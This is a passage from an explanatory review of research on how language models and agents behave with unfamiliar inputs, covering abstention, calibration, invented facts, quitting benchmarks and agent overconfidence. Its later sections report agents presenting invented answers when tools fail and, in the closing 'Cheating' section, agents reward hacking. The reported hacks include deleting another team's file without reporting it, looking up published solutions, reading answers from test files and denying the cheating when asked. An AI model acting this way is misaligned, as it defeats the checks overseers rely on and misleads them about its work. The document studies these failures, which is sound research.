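Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning under two reward schemes. Both gave 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. A blind guess among the four MMLU options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is

$$0.25\times 2+0.75\times(-3)=-1.75$$

This is better than the −3 for abstaining in the first scheme and worse than the 0 in the second. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed at random, and those trained under the second increasingly abstained. The penalty for a wrong answer was the same in both schemes, so the penalty alone didn't produce caution.

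Under the second scheme, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $5p-3$, so answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 60%. A blind guess on TriviaQA, which might be right one time in a thousand, has an expected reward of −2.995. Under the first scheme, any chance of being right makes answering better than abstaining.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the models to abstain on 50% of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions. This helped because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model produces. The CoinRun agent, by comparison, had never received a reward for stopping.

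Checking every fact in longer answers by hand is too slow, so developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict the reward. Reward models also have default predictions for unfamiliar answers. A reward model's predictions on unfamiliar test answers moved toward "correct" when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, and toward "false" when they were all false.

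Giving unfamiliar claims high rewards by default is dangerous because reinforcement learning favors answers with high predicted rewards, so it will reinforce invented facts that the reward model overrates. Kang and colleagues compared two reward models for writing short biographies and plot summaries. The standard one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which included true facts that Llama 2 7B lacked, so unfamiliar claims often had high rewards. The conservative one learned from Llama 2 7B's own answers, which tended to be false where its knowledge ran out, so unfamiliar claims mostly had low rewards.

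| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning wrote about the same number of true facts. The improvement came from fewer false ones.

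### Neurons that move predictions toward word frequencies

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in small language models that move predictions toward or away from the token frequencies of the training text, which are a base model's optimal constant solution (OCS). They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose public training text let them count the tokens.

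If every token's logit equals the logarithm of its frequency $f_i$, softmax returns exactly the frequencies:

$$\frac{e^{\ln f_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ln f_j}}=f_i$$

The list of log frequencies therefore defines a direction in the space of logits. Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron in the last layer at its average value and measured how the predictions changed. They then repeated the test while keeping the logits from moving along the frequency direction. This removed much of the effect for a few neurons, so these neurons had affected predictions largely through word frequencies. They call these token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

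The less confident Pythia's predictions were, the closer they tended to be to the token frequencies. This is partly a mathematical necessity, because a prediction that is certain of one word must be far from the frequencies. But an uncertain model could have spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, which would have put its predictions some distance from the frequencies. The result is therefore evidence that Pythia defaults to the token frequencies when it is uncertain, at least on ordinary text.

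When the activation of one of the neurons rises, the model's predictions move toward the token frequencies, even though the neuron lowers the logits of common words and raises those of rare ones. This happens because the model on average overpredicts common words, so making them less likely brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies. The neuron also reduces confidence, which raises the loss on tokens the model would have predicted correctly.

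Other neurons, called entropy neurons, lower confidence in all tokens at once. They enlarge the values that enter the final layer normalisation, but in directions that barely affect the logits. The normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, so all the logits shrink. In GPT-2 Small, one such neuron is especially active when a passage repeats and the model becomes very confident about what comes next. Preventing this extra activity reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%.

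These mechanisms make the prediction of the next word more cautious by moving it toward word frequencies, but this doesn't produce an "I don't know". A useful refusal has to come from later training.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such a refusal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace its neurons. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a place or a kind of request. The researchers mapped how the features affected one another and the answer, then tested their explanations by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

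One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model didn't recognise. Given an unfinished sentence about the sport he played, without the usual chat format, the model completed it with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he played, the model apologised and said it had no definitive record of him.

Refusal is the default in a chat because the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question. Unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers.

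Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. However, strengthening the "unknown name" features for Jordan did not make the model refuse, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

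The model can give a wrong answer when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Those features were inactive for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, and the model declined to name a paper.

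In these examples, the model's caution depended on whether the name was familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether it knew the answer. The model may therefore be less likely to give false answers about completely unknown subjects than about partly known ones. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, although neither study shows how training produced this particular circuit.

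### Invented facts, degenerate text and repetition

Models that don't abstain fall back on other behaviours, which vary with the size of the model and the length of the answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists longer than they could correctly complete. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They classified each item as correct, invented or repeated.

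Within a single answer, models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repetitions. This pattern held for every model and dataset tested, and the probability that a random order would fit equally well was below one in 100 million. Between inventing items and repeating text exactly, models often produced what the researchers call degenerate text, such as earlier sentences with small changes. The researchers measured this decline by dividing the number of different tokens by the length of the text. Wikipedia passages usually scored 0.7 to 0.8, while text from weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

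Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves when they ran out of facts, while larger ones invented more. When the prompts asked about people who don't exist, invented items rose from about 15% of the total in models with fewer than a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. No Pythia model abstained. Longer pretraining also shifted models from repetition toward invention, as did instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The largest Llama 3 chat model was an exception and often stopped early or changed the subject.

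A model asked for 25 items has to continue, but the pattern persisted when no length was required, with average repetitions falling from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones and invented items rising from 2.9 to 6.2. Asking for caution helped only some models. Base versions of Llama 3 often changed the subject after seeing three examples of lists that ended properly. But when Ivgi and colleagues told chat models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented more than they had without the instruction.

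Unlike reversion to a constant, both kinds of fallback still depend on the prompt, since an invented colour fits the question and a repetition copies earlier text. Neither necessarily comes with low confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small became much more confident when text repeated, and Ivgi and colleagues note that once a model has settled on a fallback, it may assign high probabilities to the chosen words. A detector that flags low confidence could therefore miss a model that repeats itself because it lacks the knowledge to continue.

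The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since trained their models to decline to answer more often. The comparison between stronger and weaker models still gives reason not to treat a coherent answer as evidence of knowledge, because a fluent invention is harder to spot than text that repeats itself.

### Why base models are calibrated and chat models are not

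Researchers have described language models both as well calibrated and as overconfident. Plaut resolves the contradiction by separating base models from chat models. On multiple-choice questions, base models are well calibrated, and their calibration improves as they become more capable. Chat models are overconfident at every level of capability.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the calibration of base models by the cross-entropy loss. Take all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let $\hat q$ be their total probability according to the model and $q$ the share of real text that they make up. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescaling so that everything still adds up to 1, changes the loss by

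$$-q\ln s+\ln(s\hat q+1-\hat q)$$

The derivative at $s=1$ is $\hat q-q$. If the model gives these responses 90% of the probability but they make up only 70% of real text, the derivative is 0.2, so slightly reducing $s$ would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training can keep improving it in this way until the two percentages match.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have this property. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first is right with probability 70%, and the model chooses it with probability $c$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

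$$0.7c+0.3(1-c)=0.3+0.4c$$

The reward is highest at $c=1$, so training pushes the model to choose the first answer every time. Its softmax confidence is then 100%, although it is right only 70% of the time. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning.

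The same example suggests why some information about uncertainty survives training. If the first answer had a 51% chance of being right, the slope would be 0.02 instead of 0.4, and training would push much more weakly toward certainty. Answers with stronger support would then tend to get higher confidence, even though all the confidence figures were too high.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) reports tests of 14 chat models on five collections of multiple-choice questions, with two wordings of the instructions. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% of the questions correctly. For Falcon 7B, which answered 29% correctly, it was 52%, where 50% is chance. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had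 no significant correlation with calibration error.

Confidence can therefore help a chat model decide when to abstain, given a suitable threshold. Plaut and colleagues chose thresholds using only 20 questions with known answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 point in one version and 2 in another. Abstaining when confidence fell below the threshold substantially improved scores in both versions. A calibrated model could have used thresholds of 50% and 67% without those questions, because at those confidence levels answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

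### Calibrated models that still invent facts

Good calibration doesn't make a base model cautious. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated prediction gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. The model isn't overconfident, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. As with the image classifiers that had no option to abstain, accurate uncertainty doesn't prevent wrong answers.

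Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a lower limit on invented facts. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that can say "I don't know". They consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, and ask how many appear exactly once in the training data. A classical estimate from statistics treats the share of such facts as the chance that the next one will be completely new. If $r$ is this share, $N$ is the number of training examples and each question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers, then with 99% probability the error rate is at least

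$$r-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the calibration error at one particular threshold. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates for each birthday, 20% of the facts appearing once and perfect calibration, the limit is about 18%.

A model can avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, but it then abstains more often than its training text does, which makes the miscalibration term $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that invented facts are inevitable only for base models. In this sense, some loss of calibration is desirable, because it can come from extra abstaining. The overconfidence that Plaut and colleagues measured is a different kind of miscalibration, since the multiple-choice tests compared confidence with correctness.

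### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that chat models still make these errors instead of abstaining because most tests discourage abstention. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess can't lower the score and may raise it, however unlikely it is to be right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

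Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64. A developer who trains or selects models by this score will prefer the second, although it gave 36 false answers.

The remedy they propose is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

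$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a target of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists it as 2, which doesn't match its formula). With that penalty, the model that abstained would still score 60, and the one that guessed would score 64 − 108 = −44.

This is mainly an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by training models under different scoring rules. Kang and colleagues' two reward schemes come close to such a test, since raising the reward for abstaining from −3 to 0 was enough to change how models responded to unfamiliar questions. Scoring can explain why post-training doesn't stop models from guessing, but not why they start, because base models invent facts before anyone rewards their answers.

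Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction when they asked it for Kalai's birthday, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Comparing the answers would have exposed the guessing, since a model that has learned a birthday should give the same date each time.

### How often current models guess

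The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers. It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%.

The rate varied widely among leading models in fall 2026. In October, around the time of Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All four models are highly capable, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a model guesses. The range suggests that differences in training matter a great deal, but the companies haven't published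 enough detail to show which ones.

A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By contrast, the most accurate model on that leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43 overall. That score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 24% wrongly, which is 73% of the questions it didn't get right.

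Overall scores on the test have improved. Among the first 40 models, only four gave more right answers than wrong ones and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score on the 2026 leaderboard was 44, and some of the gain came from models guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives less hallucination as one of two reasons that model rose in the firm's general ranking.

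That ranking now rewards some restraint. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If $c$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly and $a$ the share it declines, the two parts contribute

$$10c+\frac{5a}{1-c}$$

For a model with $c=0.6$ and $a=0.2$, answering a question it would otherwise decline raises this sum only if the answer is more than about 77% likely to be right. This rule is stricter than scoring right answers minus wrong ones, where the threshold is 50%. The other 85% of the ranking comes from different tests, including a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues found that nine tests, including the original version of that exam, gave no credit for abstaining.

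### From declining questions to declining actions

Abstaining is unusually easy in question answering because "I don't know" is always available and harmless, and a developer can write thousands of examples of it. An agent has no single response that is safe in every situation, since the cautious action may be to stop, undo a change or finish the task. Training a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact may not teach it which of these to choose.

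Missing facts are only one kind of unfamiliarity, and agents will probably meet new combinations of familiar things more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal circuit switched off when a name was familiar, and the Karpathy example shows that this can happen even when the model doesn't know the requested fact. If a similar mechanism governs actions, an agent could fail to be cautious in a new situation made up of familiar parts. The experiment tested names and short answers, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with actions.

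Confidence also means something different when a model acts than when it takes a multiple-choice test. In the test, the probability of the letter B is a probability that B is the answer. When an agent writes a command to delete a folder, the probability of each word indicates only how likely the model is to write it. The model could be almost certain how to phrase the command and have no information about whether anyone needs the folder. Plaut acknowledges that multiple-choice questions don't reflect the many-step tasks that people increasingly use language models for.

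A high guess rate on a quiz could also exaggerate the danger. AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, while an agent with a search tool can look up a birthday it can't recall. But this depends on the agent detecting that it lacks the answer, and a model that confidently supplies a date may not search.

The largest difference is in how much harm mistakes can do. Tests usually give every wrong answer the same penalty, but an agent's errors range from a misspelt file name to the loss of a company's records. If a successful action gains 1 and a failure loses $\ell$, acting is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above $\ell/(1+\ell)$, which is 99.9% for $\ell=1{,}000$. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions to find useful thresholds for penalties of 1 and 2. But to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand such actions, a developer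 would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, all drawn from the situations where the agent will act.

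## Tests of language model agents

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 language models, acting as agents, would stop when a task became risky. The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, in which another language model simulates the tools' responses. Many tasks involved things like bank accounts, medical records or door locks, where a mistake could have serious consequences. The user's request was harmless but left out something the agent needed to know, and the simulator was designed to make failure more likely.

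Each model attempted every task under three prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third told the agent that it must quit if it had no next action that it knew to be harmless, or if it needed more information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit while a safe action remained. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

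Offering the option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The precise instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. In one task, the user asked the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Under the standard prompt, the agent assumed the first was right. When offered the option to quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. It stopped and asked only when given the precise instructions.

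| Model | Quit rate with precise instructions | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, precise instructions | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 | 0.39 | +0.15 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the average includes models that hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models, most of which seldom quit, gained about 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness.

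### What the quitting experiment leaves open

Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling the agent to be careful. That would take another prompt that urges caution without mentioning quitting. Llama 3.3 70B's average safety rose by more than quitting can explain. With the precise instructions, the model quit only 3 of the 144 tasks, which could have raised the average by at most 0.06, but the average rose by 0.12. With the second prompt, it rose by 0.10 even though the model never quit. Either the wording changed how the model handled the tasks it continued, or differences this small are noise.

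A comparison with random quitting would also help. The evaluator gives a full 3 for safety to an agent that takes no risky action, so an agent can earn that score by quitting immediately. If a model with an average safety of $s$ quit a randomly chosen share $q$ of its tasks at the start, its expected average would be

$$s+q\,(3-s)$$

For Claude 4 Sonnet this gives 2.45, above the 2.22 it achieved. GPT-4o also scored below its estimate, while GPT-5 scored 2.11, above its estimate of 1.93. Some models may have quit only after a risky step, or quit tasks that weren't the most dangerous, so the safety scores alone don't show that the models were good at identifying dangerous tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's nearly unchanged helpfulness is somewhat better evidence, but its helpfulness score under the standard prompt was only about 1 out of 3, which left little room for it to fall.

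The agents' need for precise instructions counts against the idea that caution appears automatically. Kang and colleagues' image classifiers moved toward their default without being told to, but the agents mostly carried on until the prompt told them when to stop. Their caution therefore looks like instruction-following, although the prompt didn't mention Bitcoin addresses and the agent had to recognise that danger itself. Bonagiri and colleagues report no quit rate for the standard prompt, so their results don't show how often agents stopped without being told to.

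The experiment also didn't establish that the tasks were far from the models' training data. Notes, bank transfers and vague requests are all common. Plaut points out that even a situation unlike anything in a model's post-training may resemble something in its pretraining.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and should refuse the other or ask for clarification, so an agent that never does anything can't get full marks. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools. For example, a file's description might give its date as 2024 while the official register gives 2025.

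An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. If it acted with probability $p$ whatever the task, it would pass a share $p(1-p)$ of the pairs, which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Models' skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at recognising when not to act.

Some agents recognised the problem and stopped too late, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel first and then find that no suitable seat existed. It would report the failure honestly, but the traveller would have no flight. A chatbot that declines at the end of its answer has usually done no harm, but an agent has to check before it takes an irreversible step.

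The benchmark doesn't measure distance from the training data, but such a measure might not help. Two of its tasks that differ in one date are probably about equally familiar to the model, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would treat them alike, even though the agent should act on one and ask a question about the other. Moving the coin in CoinRun created the same problem.

### Missing and broken tools

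Agents can also face tasks they have no means of completing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks from four existing collections, each with a fixed set of tools. The researchers made tasks impossible by hiding the tools they depended on. Earlier tests had replaced tools with similar ones or removed information from the request, but agents could sometimes find another way to succeed. The models had only a limited ability to recognise that a task was impossible, whether they worked alone or in groups.

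Agents respond in more varied ways when tools fail partway through a task. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on a real file system with databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Over 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and gave the correct result in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. In 6% to 26% of runs, they presented a wrong answer as fact.

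The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When a tool refused a request, agents tended to report that they had failed. When it returned only part of the data, they invented answers in up to 38% of runs. Missing data is easier to overlook than a refusal, because an incomplete table can look complete. Refusals such as "permission denied" are also very common in text about computers, so agents may have reported failure more often because the fault was familiar. If so, this is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity made agents cautious, but the researchers didn't measure how familiar each fault was.

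A monitor compared the agent's claims with what the tools had returned and sent the agent instructions on what to correct. This lowered the rate of invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the rate of correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%. Removing the agents' written reasoning increased the rate of invented answers by 8.3 percentage points.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

An agent able to predict when it was likely to fail could stop or ask for help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this ability on 100 difficult programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. For each attempt, they asked a separate copy of the same model at several points to estimate the probability of success.

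| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after reviewing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were heavily overconfident about finished work. Their confidence fell while they worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 became too pessimistic. Confidence fell by about the same amount in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so the drop is not good evidence of growing caution. An agent that stopped when its estimated chance of success dropped below 50% would have abandoned attempts that were going to succeed almost as readily as those that were going to fail.

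Seeing more of the work didn't clearly improve the estimates. The AUROC for telling successes from failures was 62% for GPT and 64% for Claude before work began, and 58% and 55% after it was finished. These differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but one example suggests why seeing the work might not help. A reviewer that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success because it depended on an obscure browser setting. A reviewer that saw the finished code, which was wrong, thought it looked sensible and gave it an 82% chance.

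Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. Among failed attempts, the share that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT, the change lowered confidence in good and bad code equally, so the estimates became more realistic on average but no more useful for identifying failures. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad code than for good code, but the difference could have been due to chance.

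These results concern task difficulty rather than distance from the training data, which Kaddour and colleagues didn't measure. The tasks came from ordinary software projects, and a model can be overconfident about a familiar kind of task simply because the task is hard.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

When an agent fails, it might fail the same way every time or differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

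$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average output is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual outputs differ from that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that is due to variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where the sums run over all the tasks. At 0, every mistake is the same on each attempt. At 1, the model is right on average and its mistakes are all scatter.

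For programming tasks, the researchers scored each attempt by which automatic tests the code passed, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent passes a certain test with probability $p$. Its expected squared error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Its error-incoherence on that test is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

Error-incoherence depends on how often an agent succeeds as well as how erratically it behaves. On a single test, an agent that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that passes 10% of the time has 10%. Across several tests, agents with the same average score can have different error-incoherence. For example, an agent that always passes one test and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each test half the time has 50%.

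For multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for each option, and the researchers used the cross-entropy loss. It splits in a similar way:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f(c)\bigr]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the correct option, $y$ is the distribution that puts all the probability on $c$, $f$ is the model's prediction on one attempt, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over attempts, computed by averaging log probabilities and rescaling. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

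The tests included questions about AI safety, hard science questions from GPQA, and questions from MMLU, the general exam that Kang and colleagues also used. They also included the programming tasks and an artificial task in which small transformers imitated a mathematical procedure step by step. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

In all these settings, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this, and the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were noticeably more inconsistent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate. The same held for programming attempts with more actions.

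This comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model might reason for longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging many answers also reduced inconsistency, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Agents often can't use this method because some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated and averaged.

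### Model size and inconsistency

The evidence on whether larger models are more inconsistent is mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In the artificial task, larger transformers reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up a greater share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues also asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent, though the rankings measure people's impressions rather than behaviour.

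The researchers predict from these results that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is a long extrapolation from models of up to 32 billion weights. It also depends on how incoherence is measured, because a model that improves from passing a test 10% of the time to 90% will seem more incoherent by definition. The researchers believe that training rewarded the right thing for their tasks, and they expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

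### Why inconsistent errors need not be harmless or unfamiliar

Inconsistency across attempts is a poor guide to how much damage each attempt does. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in 5 of every 100 runs. Its error rate is 5%, its squared bias is 0.25% and its variance is 4.75%, so 95% of its error counts as incoherent, even though the folder is lost in each of those five runs. A programming agent that writes a different faulty function each time may do no damage if the tests catch every fault. Error-incoherence also can't show whether an agent pursued a goal within any one attempt, because it compares the results of separate attempts. The figures in the folder example would be the same if the agent had carried out a careful plan to delete the folder in those five runs.

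Inconsistent errors don't indicate unfamiliar inputs either. MMLU is a well-known public exam, and the researchers didn't measure how far its questions were from the training data.

The measure helps distinguish inconsistency from reversion. A model that reverted to an even spread on a four-option question would give each option 25% on every attempt. Its loss would be 1.39, all of it bias, because the predictions never change. High error-incoherence means that a model's predictions vary between attempts, which a stable default would not produce. This variation isn't caution either, because the models could express uncertainty through their probabilities and their predictions still varied.

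### Cheating

Reward hacking means satisfying the literal terms of a check without doing the job. It is a particularly clear example of skilled behaviour going wrong, because finding a loophole often takes some ability. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of these tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

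*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also varied widely within companies. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while the rates for Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Small differences may mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 was 1.2% to 7.8%.

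The test doesn't measure how agents behave when the stakes are high, or how unfamiliar a scenario is. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that completes the task honestly from one that honestly fails, so a low cheating rate is no evidence that an agent asks for help when it should. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the inference people are most likely to draw from the results. Testing that inference would take pairs of scenarios with the same loophole and different stakes. Anthropic research mentioned by Faisal offers some indirect support, because models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

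GPT-6.2 Astra was restrained about exploiting loopholes but had a high guess rate on AA-Omniscience, so caution doesn't seem to be a single trait.

Cheating is common in cybersecurity tests, where agents try to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on such tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

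Instructions can also reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models and 23 tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, 37% of the apparent successes involved it. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's files. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems.

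Nothing suggests that these tasks were far from the training data. Solutions to some of them were on the internet, so the models may have seen similar tasks many times. Even on a familiar task, an agent can competently do the wrong thing if the check on its work has a loophole.

Seeing another agent cheat can make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

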